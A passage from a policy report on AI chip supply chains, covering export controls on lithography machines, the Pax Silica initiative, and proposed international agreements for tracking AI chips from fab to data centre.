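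A complete export block would do more damage than the one on Nexperia, whose customers could still hope for the 30% of shipments that came from outside Dongguan and could turn to other companies. If Taiwan's packaging plants or South Korea's memory plants stopped exporting, AI companies would have almost no other suppliers. The same dependence makes export controls effective. The countries involved want to be able to cut off supplies to China but not to each other, and the concentration of the supply chain makes both possible.

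China has less power over accelerators than it had over Nexperia, because no Chinese company owns an essential step of their production. But China does supply raw materials. In October 2025 it announced licensing rules for foreign goods containing its rare earths, with case-by-case review for uses in advanced chips, but suspended them after the Trump–Xi meeting. AI servers also contain many simple power chips like Nexperia's. A shortage of these chips could delay servers, but companies that buy accelerators for tens of thousands of dollars each can easily outbid carmakers for them.

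The Korean memory plants in China are a closer parallel. If SK Hynix does send wafers from Wuxi to South Korea and back for the EUV step, either government could stop them halfway. If China tried to seize the plant, it might be left with wafers it could not finish.

The dispute also suggests that a government loses leverage over simple chips sooner than over advanced ones. Nexperia's Chinese unit had replacement wafers in trial production within a year. After TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, SMIC took about three years to provide a 7-nanometre phone processor, and Huawei is still short of AI chips in 2026.

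The most useful comparison for governability may be with countries about to host advanced fabs. A host government that took over a TSMC fab against the company's wishes could be in the same position as the Chinese authorities in Dongguan, with a building, machines and workers but without essential inputs. It would still need chip designs, spare parts and technical help from abroad, and the finished processors would need memory and packaging. It could easily stop the fab's exports, but it would struggle to supply a buyer whom TSMC and the US government had refused. The earlier model, by contrast, assumed that a banned buyer could get chips as soon as one country was willing to sell. The host government's position would be stronger if the country also had its own foundry, process technology and packaging plants, as South Korea does and Japan hopes to.

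## How chip-making countries have coordinated: lithography controls and Pax Silica

The governments whose companies supply advanced fabs can deny China far more by acting together than any one of them can alone. So far they have coordinated mainly on chipmaking machines, for which the United States, the Netherlands and Japan aligned their export controls in 2023. These three countries' record is the best evidence of how long coordination takes and what it fails to cover. Pax Silica, a US-led declaration of December 2025, has many more members but commits them to much less.

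### One EUV machine, 2018–2019

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. US officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves, but Reuters reported in January 2020 that they had found the machine's American parts did not put it over the 25% threshold for US controls. They then tried to persuade the Dutch government to stop the sale, holding at least four rounds of talks and raising the matter again when Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited the White House in July 2019. The Dutch government did not renew the licence, and the $150 million machine never shipped. ASML has not sent an EUV machine to China since.

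It took about a year to stop one sale by one company, even though there was only one other government to persuade and the circumstances were favourable. ASML had other buyers for every EUV machine it could build, and the Dutch government already had the power to refuse the sale because EUV machines were on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list.

### What the Wassenaar Arrangement left out

The Wassenaar Arrangement dates from 1996 and replaced CoCom, a Cold War committee in which each Western member could veto the others' sales of listed goods to the Soviet bloc. Wassenaar has no veto, so each of its 42 members decides for itself which goods on the shared list to license. A member may approve a sale that another has refused, though for the more sensitive goods it is supposed to tell the others.

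The list covers any lithography machine that uses light with a wavelength below 193 nanometres, which includes EUV at 13.5 nanometres. The generation before EUV uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light at exactly 193 nanometres. The best DUV machines are called immersion machines, because they shine the light through a film of water to sharpen the image. Wassenaar controls them only if the smallest feature they can print is 45 nanometres or less, according to this formula:

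smallest feature = 0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather, and it is 1.35 for ASML's immersion machines. The formula gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres, so the list does not cover these machines. ASML advertises a resolution of 38 nanometres. If the formula used 0.25, the physical limit for a single exposure, instead of 0.35, the result would be 36 nanometres and the machines would need a licence.

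This omission matters for AI because a fab that exposes each layer several times can print finer patterns than the formula suggests. TSMC's first 7-nanometre process, in 2018, used immersion machines and no EUV. SMIC later used immersion machines to make 7-nanometre processors for Huawei.

Wassenaar decides by consensus, so changing even one number in a formula requires the agreement of every member, including Russia. A 2023 article in The Diplomat notes that the invasion of Ukraine exposed the problem of relying on a body to which Russia belongs. Even without Russia, 41 governments would have had to agree, most of them from countries that make no chipmaking machines. Taiwan, which has the most important fabs, is not a member. Governments have since worked around the list by adopting matching controls separately. In September 2024, BIS began to waive some of its licence requirements, including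 those for certain chipmaking tools, for countries that had adopted equivalent rules.

### From the US rules to the Dutch and Japanese ones

Khan recommended in January 2021 that the United States and its allies jointly restrict both EUV and immersion machines, and advised against acting alone where China could turn to other suppliers. But in October 2022 the US government acted alone. Besides restricting AI chips, its rules required a licence for American tools going to Chinese fabs that made advanced memory or logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below. They also barred Americans from supporting such fabs without a licence. Lam Research, one of the largest American toolmakers, expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion in sales in 2023, while its Japanese and Dutch competitors could keep selling.

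| Date | Step | Days after the US rules of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | US rules on chips and chipmaking tools | 0 |
| 27 January 2023 | The US, the Netherlands and Japan reach an agreement | 112 |
| 23 July 2023 | Japan starts licensing 23 types of equipment | 289 |
| 1 September 2023 | The Netherlands starts licensing newer immersion machines | 329 |
| 1 January 2024 | ASML's last licences for these machines expire | 451 |
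| 7 September 2024 | The Netherlands adds two older immersion models | 701 |
| 1 April 2025 | The Netherlands adds more measuring and inspection tools | 907 |

The three governments agreed in less than four months, and the Netherlands and Japan then took another six or seven months to write their rules and bring them into force. The Dutch government used a provision of EU law that lets one member state control goods for reasons of public security, so it did not have to wait for the other 26 member states. ASML had licences to fill existing orders until the end of 2023, although the government revoked some of them shortly before they expired. The full delay for the newer immersion machines was therefore about 15 months.

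The Dutch rule also covered fewer machines than the US government wanted. It applied to those that could align one layer of a chip with another to within 1.5 nanometres, which meant the NXT:2000i and later models. Two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, are slightly less accurate but can still make advanced chips with repeated exposures. In November 2023 the US government claimed authority over exports of these models to advanced Chinese fabs, even if the machines contained only a trace of American technology. The Dutch government took over the licensing ten months later. Until then, the most worrying buyers needed a US licence for a Dutch machine, which the Dutch government had wanted to avoid.

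Servicing was another gap. An immersion machine needs spare parts, software updates and visits from engineers throughout its life. In October 2022, US rules stopped Americans from servicing tools in advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron could send other staff. In 2024, US officials pressed the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict this work. That September, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened Japan with economic retaliation if it agreed, and that Toyota feared losing access to critical minerals.

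### What China bought in the meantime

ASML's annual results give a fairly good measure of how much the delay and the gaps allowed China to buy. ASML's sales of machines to China were about €2.2 billion in 2022, €6.4 billion in 2023 and €8.9 billion in 2024. China's share of its machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, when the Dutch rule took effect. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales also passed 40% in the second half of that year.

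China spent €4.2 billion more on ASML machines in 2023 than it would have at the 2022 rate, enough to buy about 60 immersion machines at around €70 million each. This is an upper estimate of the effect of the delay. ASML said that many of the 2023 deliveries were for earlier orders it could not fill while other customers had priority. Many of the machines also went to fabs making older chips, which the controls were not meant to stop.

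Sales kept rising in 2024, after ASML had stopped shipping the newer immersion machines, so the gaps in the rules probably let through more equipment than the delay did. American rules had gaps too, as well as Dutch and Japanese ones. In October 2025 the House Select Committee on China found that the five largest toolmakers, three of them American, had sold Chinese companies $38 billion of equipment in 2024, 66% more than in 2022.

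China could buy so much partly because the rules often depended on which fab would receive a tool. Immersion machines are useful in both older and more advanced fabs. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* describes lawmakers' concern that five Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei, could buy equipment for older fabs and later move it to more advanced ones.

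Coordination also had drawbacks for the partners. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its rule, China announced export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. Japanese companies had been wary even before the agreement. *US Allies, Partners, and Friends*, a 2023 chapter by Teece and Linden, cites a survey of 100 companies important to Japan's economic security. Most saw China as a significant risk, but none planned to reduce its share of sales there. More of them reported higher costs from American trade restrictions (59.5%) than from Chinese ones (33.8%).

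Teece and Linden conclude that partners will not keep up export controls that only cost their companies business in China. They recommend lowering trade barriers among the partners to offset some of the loss. Khan had similarly suggested that public research funding could compensate companies and help persuade allies. By late 2026, the US government had turned to threats instead.

### Congress sets a deadline for allies

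The MATCH Act (its full name begins "Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware") would write controls on chipmaking equipment into American law. Members of both parties introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 20 days later, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). It has two main parts, which Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* describes:

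- A ban on exporting immersion machines to anywhere in China, whoever the buyer is. The original bill also banned a type of etching tool, but an amendment removed it.
- Restrictions on five Chinese chip companies, which the bill names.

Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the US government would extend the foreign direct product rule to their companies' machines. The deadline is less than half the time the Netherlands took in 2022 and 2023, but meeting it is not impossible. The US government tightened its rules on some measuring and inspection tools in December 2024, and new Dutch controls on such tools took effect 120 days later. But those controls affected very little of ASML's business, and a ban on all immersion machines would affect much more.

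The bill's sponsors also want to protect American companies. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* quotes Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, as complaining that American restrictions on equipment are stronger than those of close allies. By July the bill was one of three China measures that lawmakers wanted to attach to the annual defence bill. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that China's government called the measures a threat to global supply chains.

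On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three measures in the defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to add them, though Congress has yet to pass the bill. Negotiators had softened the servicing rules, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not be banned from doing so. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, down from 36% in 2024, so the Dutch have less to lose than in 2024.

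One of the other two measures would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The ban may help persuade allies, who could otherwise ask why ASML should give up Chinese sales while Nvidia seeks more. They can still raise that objection about the H200, which the US government licenses for sale to China case by case.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that the act would make the controls very hard to change, while an administration can now alter them as it likes. A Dutch minister might more easily accept a permanent loss of business if the United States could not drop its own controls in a trade deal the following year. However, a law is also harder to adjust when an ally offers most but not all of what Washington wants. If the US government extends its rule despite ASML's objections, it will be using its power against the Netherlands,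 the country it most needs for EUV. Farrell and Newman's argument that American power erodes fastest when allies turn away applies here more than almost anywhere else.

### What Pax Silica promises

The State Department launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025 to bring together countries that supply AI's minerals, energy, chips and data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven countries that signed the Pax Silica declaration at the launch: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026, 25 countries had signed. A separate 2026 document on the benefits of AI had 35 signatories.

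India was not in the first group of signatories and signed on the last day of the AI summit it hosted in February 2026, according to *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026). Taiwan, the Netherlands, Canada and the European Union were then taking part without having signed, as Business Today reported in *Pax Silica membership positions India at the heart* (2026). The initiative had therefore begun without the signatures of Taiwan, which makes nearly all advanced processors, and the Netherlands, which makes all EUV machines. The Netherlands signed in June, together with Germany and Argentina, according to *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026).

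Taiwan took part without signing the *Pax Silica Declaration*, perhaps because many members have no diplomatic relations with it. Its interests also differ from theirs, since the declaration calls for "reducing excessive dependencies" and the world's largest dependency in AI chips is on Taiwan.

The declaration is not binding. The signatories "affirm", "encourage" and "endeavor", and the text provides for no deadlines, votes or penalties. The closest it comes to export controls is a sentence on the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technology, which leaves each government's existing policy in place. The wording also differs between published copies. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the December text, which refers to President Trump's call for a new era of economic diplomacy, but the copy on a Lithuanian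 government website does not include that sentence.

In its first year, Pax Silica has worked mostly on investment and trade. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. In August it invited bids for a "Silicon Highway", a cargo-verification system that would begin in Panama and cost up to $50 million. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the $250 million the government had spent, or whether anyone had won the Panama contract by mid-November (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain*, 2026).

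The Silicon Highway is the project closest to chip governance, because it would compare customs declarations, cargo manifests and shipping records to find suspicious shipments. If it spread to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, both members, it might help catch smuggled accelerators. It starts in Panama, which is an odd choice because accelerators can be shipped by air.

On 15 November 2026 ten members also signed the San Francisco Declaration, which sets up five working groups, including one on technology security. It defines sensitive technologies, including components and production know-how whose transfer could pose a military risk. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration creates no trade bans or treaty obligations. Japan, South Korea and India signed, but Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany did not. In *San Francisco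 Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily nevertheless called the group an exclusive small circle that was blockading the AI supply chain.

Pax Silica has not blockaded anything so far, and countries do not seem to gain much trust by joining. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration four days before the new BIS rule took effect, yet it is one of the countries that need a US licence for AI chips under that rule.

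### Earlier plans for a chip alliance

The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) observes that Pax Silica is not the first attempt of its kind. In March 2022 the United States proposed a "Chip 4" group with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Teece and Linden report that Japan and Taiwan accepted quickly, but South Korea hesitated because of its business in China. The group also did not include the Netherlands, so it could not have settled the question of lithography.

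The 2023 article in The Diplomat proposed a "Semi7" that would add the Netherlands, Germany and Britain, with the European Union as an observer. It argued that existing groups had either too few chip-making countries or too many others. Members would first map the supply chain together, then coordinate subsidies and, hardest of all, export controls.

| Group | Members | Includes Taiwan? | Includes the Netherlands? | Joint controls on chips or tools? |
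|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42, including Russia | No | Yes | A shared list, changed by consensus |
| Chip 4 (2022) | 4 | Yes | No | No |
| Lithography agreement (2023) | 3 | No | Yes | Yes, through separate national rules |
| Semi7 (proposed 2023) | 7 | Yes | Yes | Intended |
| Pax Silica Declaration | 25 by August 2026 | Not as a signatory in February 2026 | Yes, since June 2026 | No |
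| San Francisco Declaration | 10 | No | No | No |

The smallest group is the only one that has restricted anything new, and it never published its agreement. Pax Silica grew to 25 signatories in eight months because signing requires almost nothing of them.

The Semi7 proposal answers the objection that members disagree about China by suggesting that they build the alliance on a worry they share, the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan. It acknowledges that Taiwan is the exception. An alliance formed to move chipmaking out of Taiwan would need Taiwan's consent to move much of the technology.

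### Would more governments do worse?

The lithography agreement suggests that coordination gets harder quickly as more governments join. Stopping one EUV sale took about a year with one partner. Restricting newer immersion machines took up to 15 months with two, and left gaps that Congress is still trying to close. Suppose each partner independently has an 80% chance of bringing its rules into force within a year. The chance that all of them do so is 64% with two partners and 26% with six. If India, Germany and South Korea all had to agree on each change to AI chip controls, the controls could fall far behind the technology.

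This is a real danger, but the number of governments that must agree on machine controls depends on where the machines are made. Only the Netherlands has a company that makes EUV machines, and only the Netherlands and Japan have companies that make immersion machines at this level. A new fab in Dresden or Dholera does not make Germany or India a supplier of lithography machines. Equipment controls should therefore remain about as hard to coordinate as they are now, even if more countries build fabs.

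Chip controls differ from lithography controls because each new fab gives its host government another product to license for export. The direct product rule helps because it does not require the host government to write its own law. The Dutch and Japanese governments were also unusually hard to persuade, because the lithography controls took sales from their most important chip companies. A country that has never sold accelerators to China gives up much less by agreeing not to sell them there.

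Some supporters of a broader alliance hope that hosting a fab will make a government more willing to cooperate, because it gains an industry to protect and a say in the rules. Japan's case mildly supports this. The United States agreed in mid-2022 to work with Japan on 2-nanometre chips, and Japan restricted its toolmakers in 2023. But the Netherlands also agreed to restrictions, without getting a fab. South Korea has had advanced fabs for decades and was the most reluctant member of Chip 4, because its chipmakers had so much business in China. A host's sales to China probably matter more than whether it has a fab.

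### What ASML's monopoly can and cannot control

A more solid reason for optimism is that every new leading-edge fab, wherever it is, has to buy its EUV machines from ASML. The Dutch government can refuse to license the machines for a country outside the EU, and ASML can fill a fab's order last. They should keep this power for some years. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that produced EUV light, but it had not yet made working chips, and the Chinese government's target for doing so was 2028.

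Lithography export controls are most powerful before the machines are delivered. Once a fab has its machines, it can choose its customers without approval from ASML or the Dutch government. SMIC bought its immersion machines legally, then used them to make chips for Huawei in defiance of US rules. The 2023 restrictions made it harder for SMIC to expand, but they did not control which customers it served with the machines it already had.

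A supplier that services its machines keeps some influence over the buyer after the sale. ASML can also disable its EUV machines remotely, according to a May 2024 Bloomberg report about a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan. But withholding service or disabling machines is a crude way to deal with a suspicious customer of a fab in a friendly country. If a foundry in Japan took an order from a customer like Sophgo, cutting off the foundry's maintenance would stop its phone and car chips along with the suspicious ones, and the Dutch government would have to be willing to do that to an ally.

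The Dutch government could instead set conditions when it licenses an EUV machine, for instance that the fab must check its customers and report its output of AI chips. This would give the government influence over the fab long after the sale. However, it could not do this for machines sent to Germany or Ireland, which stay within the EU's single market and need no export licence. For fabs elsewhere, it would have to set the conditions before the machines were shipped, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel already have most of the EUV machines ASML has built.

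## Proposed AI agreements that depend on a small number of fabs

The Dutch government could in principle use its lithography licences to make new fabs report their output. Several researchers want to go much further, with an international agreement that lets inspectors track every AI chip from the fab to its data centre. No government has adopted such a plan, and its supporters expect none to do so until leaders become far more worried about AI. These plans also depend on there being few fabs, and governments are now paying to build more.

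### The case for keeping chipmaking concentrated

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to postpone superintelligent AI, makes the most explicit case in *The Closing Window* that governments should preserve their option to restrain AI while doing so is still easy. He asks what might stop them from restraining it later, and leaves open whether they should restrain it today.

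His reasoning starts with the difference between training an AI model and running it. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful of chips can run the finished model. The best open models take up only about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that no copies remained. Governments therefore have to act before a large training run starts, and to prevent one they need to know where large numbers of chips are. Counting chips as they leave a few factories is much easier than finding them years later.

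Barnett concludes that governments should preserve the concentration of the supply chain. He would use export controls on chipmaking machines to keep more countries from acquiring advanced fabs. At a minimum, he would allow exports of the machines only to countries likely to accept inspections later. He considers losing track of chip production difficult to reverse, which seems right, since a fab can run for decades.

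This argument favors few sites and few host governments, and depends little on who owns the fabs. If TSMC, Intel and Samsung all made AI chips in Arizona, inspectors would deal with three companies but need access from only one government. Barnett also accepts that tracking chips is much less useful to governments that would be content with legal liability or companies' own safety reports.

### Following a chip from wafer to data centre

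Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a draft treaty that Barnett helped to write. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual calculations that chips perform) and require approval for runs above 10²². The ban is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. To enforce it, an international technical body would track AI chips through five stages:

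- Fabrication: monitors cover the fabs that make processors and those that make high-bandwidth memory.
- Testing, packaging and assembly: monitors can tell AI chips from phone chips by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices.
- Transfer: the country gives at least 14 days' notice before chips move, the technical body has to approve, and inspectors may watch.
- Installation: any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) has to be in a declared data centre. Each country updates its register of these clusters at least every 90 days.
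- Disposal: a broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors would monitor a fab. They would use cameras, stock audits and employee interviews to check that the plant has the capacity its owner declared and that nobody is making or shipping chips in secret. If an agreement required security features in the chips, inspectors would also check that the fab builds them in. Each company in the supply chain would document what it receives, stores and passes on.

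Comparing records from different companies would probably catch more than watching any one of them. Suppose a fab processes 1,000 wafers with 64 large dies on each, and 70% of the dies work. That gives 44,800 good dies, enough for 22,400 accelerators with two dies each. If the fab's owner claimed that only 68% worked, the unreported dies would be enough for 640 accelerators. An outsider would find it hard to dispute a two-point difference in yield. But if each accelerator uses eight stacks of memory, building those 640 would also take 5,120 stacks that the memory makers' records did not account for. This check gets weaker if one country hosts the processor fab, the memory plant and the packaging, as South Korea does.

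Scher and colleagues cite a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles as a precedent. For 13 years, American and Soviet inspectors could monitor the gates of certain former missile plants, weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a missile, and sometimes x-ray it. Chips are much easier to smuggle out than missiles. One person can lift a standard carrier of 25 wafers, enough for about 550 accelerators at the yield above. Inspectors would therefore have to work inside the fab, where TSMC keeps its most valuable secrets.

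A regime like this would probably have exposed Sophgo's alleged diversion of dies to Huawei, because about two million of them would never have appeared in a declared data centre.

### How the proposals differ

Scher and Thiergart had an agreement between the United States and China in mind, but they describe a range of methods without specifying which countries would be members. They note that new AI chips come from fewer than 20 fabrication facilities. The draft treaty would begin with the United States and China, which would govern it jointly through an Executive Council, with the aim of later adding almost every other country.

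Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members may export nuclear material only to countries that accept safeguards. Members would not supply large quantities of advanced chips to a country unless an international agency had found it compliant with the agency's AI safeguards. Belfield thinks the agreement needs the active participation of only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He notes that each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have just one. A basic registry would need reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

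Under Belfield's proposal, inspectors would audit random samples of chips, from fabs to data centres, instead of checking every chip. Suppose the registry lists a million chips and someone has diverted 10,000. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only 1,000 are missing, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same chance of detection. Sampling therefore works well while a dangerous project needs many chips, but requires more checks as that number falls.

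*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, examines the technical requirements of such agreements but not their membership or politics.

| Proposal | Which states must join? | What happens at a fab? | What if production spreads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | No list; written with the US and China in mind | Inspectors check capacity, stocks, output and security features | Tracking gets harder, so joint export controls on equipment should keep the number of countries low |
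| Scher and colleagues | The US and China first, then almost everyone; Taiwan by separate arrangement | Monitors track every AI chip; a fab they cannot track must stop making them | The US and China must both approve new equipment, and may cap output |
| Belfield | The US, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Auditors compare samples with the chip registry | He expects concentration to last for the foreseeable future |
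| *How to Catch a GPU* | Names none | Tracking starts at fabrication; untracked fabs must stop | The authors think this unlikely in the coming years |

Belfield's agreement depends most on concentrated chip manufacturing. Its five governments can withhold chips from the rest of the world only while nobody else can make them, since a producer outside the group could supply every country the group refused. The draft treaty is less vulnerable to new fabs, because a new fab in a member country does no harm if inspectors can work there. It depends instead on the members' ability to close a fab whose host country refuses inspection.

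The draft treaty would also give China a veto over new fabs in other countries. Members could sell each other AI chips fairly freely, but any transfer of equipment for making AI chips, even within a member country, would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council. ASML could not deliver a machine for making AI chips to TSMC in Arizona or Kumamoto unless both the United States and China approved. Scher and colleagues have a good reason for this rule. Chips go out of date within a few years, but a country could join the agreement, build a chip industry under its protection, and then leave. However, governments are building these fabs largely because China might attack Taiwan, so they would be very unlikely to let China decide whether to equip them. Negotiators could avoid some of this conflict by approving a list of planned fabs in the treaty itself.

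The treaty also covers more than AI chips. It defines any chip made at 28 nanometres or below as "advanced", and members would need permission to sell such chips to non-members. That includes everything TSMC's Dresden fab will make and some of what Tata plans to make in Dholera.

Most of the proposals rely on chip production being concentrated but don't try to stop it from spreading. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them, including the draft treaty and Scher and Thiergart's report. By their count, six would track chip production but only two would restrict exports of fab equipment. The second number should probably be three, because Scher and Thiergart also recommend such controls, so that inspectors have fewer countries to cover.

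### What one more fab would cost the inspectors

If the host cooperates, a new fab adds very little to the cost of monitoring. Suppose each fab needs 50 inspectors at $300,000 a year each, including their equipment. Monitoring five more fabs would then cost $75 million a year, about 0.1% of TSMC's capital budget for 2026. TSMC's fabs would be the cheapest to start monitoring because inspectors would already know the company's processes and record-keeping.

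An uncooperative host could seriously undermine an agreement by hiding a small share of a fab's output. The first phase of TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto, due to start making 3-nanometre chips in 2028, is small by the company's standards, but it could make processors for about 1.6 million accelerators a year. A host that hid 5% of a year's output from a fab that size would have processors for 80,000 accelerators. Even if these accelerators were no faster than H100s, together they would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under four hours. They would take about five months to reach the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP set by two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. The host would also need to obtain memory and packaging.

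The number of cooperative hosts therefore matters much less than whether any host refuses, which supports Barnett's minimum recommendation better than his broader one. Japan and Germany would probably pass his test of being likely to accept inspections. India is harder to judge because it built nuclear weapons without ever joining the NPT, though the machines going to Dholera cannot make modern AI processors. The United States may be the least certain. It has the most advanced AI companies, and an agreement with China would require it to let foreign inspectors into its fabs.

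Barnett's test is also hard to apply in advance. No verification regime exists, so no government has had to say whether it would accept one. A government that is willing when it buys the machines may also be unwilling ten years later. Conditions attached to the sale would help only if the seller were prepared to withhold parts and service afterward.

Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, warns against relying on concentration at all. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* he writes that a system that ignores the possible erosion of concentration is "building on a foundation it cannot control". His main worry is timing, because the strongest controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If development had started in April 2026, when he wrote, they would be in place between late 2031 and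 2034. By then Texas and Hokkaido may have leading-edge fabs, and China may have its own EUV machines.

Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues, in which export controls that are too strict lead the rival country to speed up its own chip development, while controls that are too loose let smuggling continue. If the model is right, Barnett's equipment controls could eventually destroy the concentration they are meant to preserve. That has not happened with EUV so far, but the growth of China's chip industry under US controls suggests the risk is real.

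### Chips already sold

Tracking new production doesn't cover chips that have already left the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million leading AI chips, of which 15.7 million can be traced to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. The data centres that Epoch AI has identified hold only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large ones.

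A million missing chips would matter a great deal under a strict limit. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousand H100s, or 0.1% of the missing chips, could reach it in about 12 days. Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the same thousand chips would need 32 years and would hardly be a concern.

Satellites can reliably pick out data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, because they need around 10 megawatts of power and cooling plants that look too large for the building. A site with 1,000 chips is hard to find because it can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic and expect authorities to register clusters of 1,000 within ten days and clusters of 100 within 100 days. They assume that governments will use sales records, inspections and informers at home. That is plausible for chips owned by companies,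 but much less so for chips that a government owns and is hiding. Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Some people object that the problem will shrink because new chips will soon far outnumber old ones. If the world's AI computing power doubles every year, chips that make up 5% of it today will make up about 0.6% in three years. Scher and colleagues answer that the danger comes from the absolute number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. They are right if the aim is to prevent even one dangerous training run. If the aim is only to keep a rival from matching the leading companies, the share matters more and the objection is a good one.

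Tracking production would at least stop the stock of hidden chips from growing. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if no new chips go untracked, inspectors only have to search for hidden ones once, when the agreement begins. Every year without tracking adds to the number of chips they would have to find.

### Needing fewer chips

More efficient training methods reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At the low end of the estimates, a model that takes 100,000 H100s to train today would take 16 in about eight years. At the high end, it would reach that number in just over two years.

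This trend could undermine the agreements sooner than new fabs would. A fab takes two or three years to build. In that time, even the lowest estimate implies the number of chips needed falls by a factor of 9 to 27, while few planned fabs would increase world output by even a tenth. Better methods also make hidden chips more useful. If 5% of the chips in a secret stock fail each year but the rest become three times as effective, the stock's effective computing power nearly triples annually.

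For this reason the draft treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, which is probably its most controversial provision. Scher and colleagues say they dislike the idea but see no alternative, because better training methods could still make AI more capable if only chips were limited. Without such restrictions, concentrated chip production might keep an agreement workable for several years, but not for decades.

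Distributed training poses a related problem. According to research that Ansari cites, companies have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) by connecting computers on different continents over the ordinary internet. These models are small by current standards, but if the method works at larger scales, a country could spread a banned training run over many sites that are each too small to notice.

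### Would China accept it?

Belfield's five supplier states are the United States and four of its partners, so China would have good reason to see his agreement as another American export control. He replies that existing controls shut China out entirely, while his plan would let it qualify for chips by accepting safeguards. His reply has weakened since 2024, because the US government has begun licensing H200 sales to China case by case. China also makes some AI chips of its own, so the five states could not cut off its supply completely.

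The draft treaty offers China much more. China would help run the agreement, could veto decisions, and would get information about TSMC's output. In return, it would have to let inspectors into the fabs that make Huawei's chips. Scher and colleagues hope that fear of superintelligent AI would eventually persuade both governments to agree, though they admit that neither was worried enough in 2025. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

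Taiwan is the most awkward part of any such agreement. It is not a party to the NPT but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and international nuclear inspectors work there under an agreement that includes the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. The precedent is useful, but the draft treaty also supports independent checks by the United States and China, and Taiwan would have strong reasons to keep Chinese officials out of TSMC's fabs. An international staff acceptable to all three governments might solve this if China trusted its reports.

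Moving fabs to Arizona would change the problem without making it easier. Taiwan would have to admit inspectors to fewer of the important fabs, but the US government would have more opportunity to hide production from China, so China would presumably demand more access.

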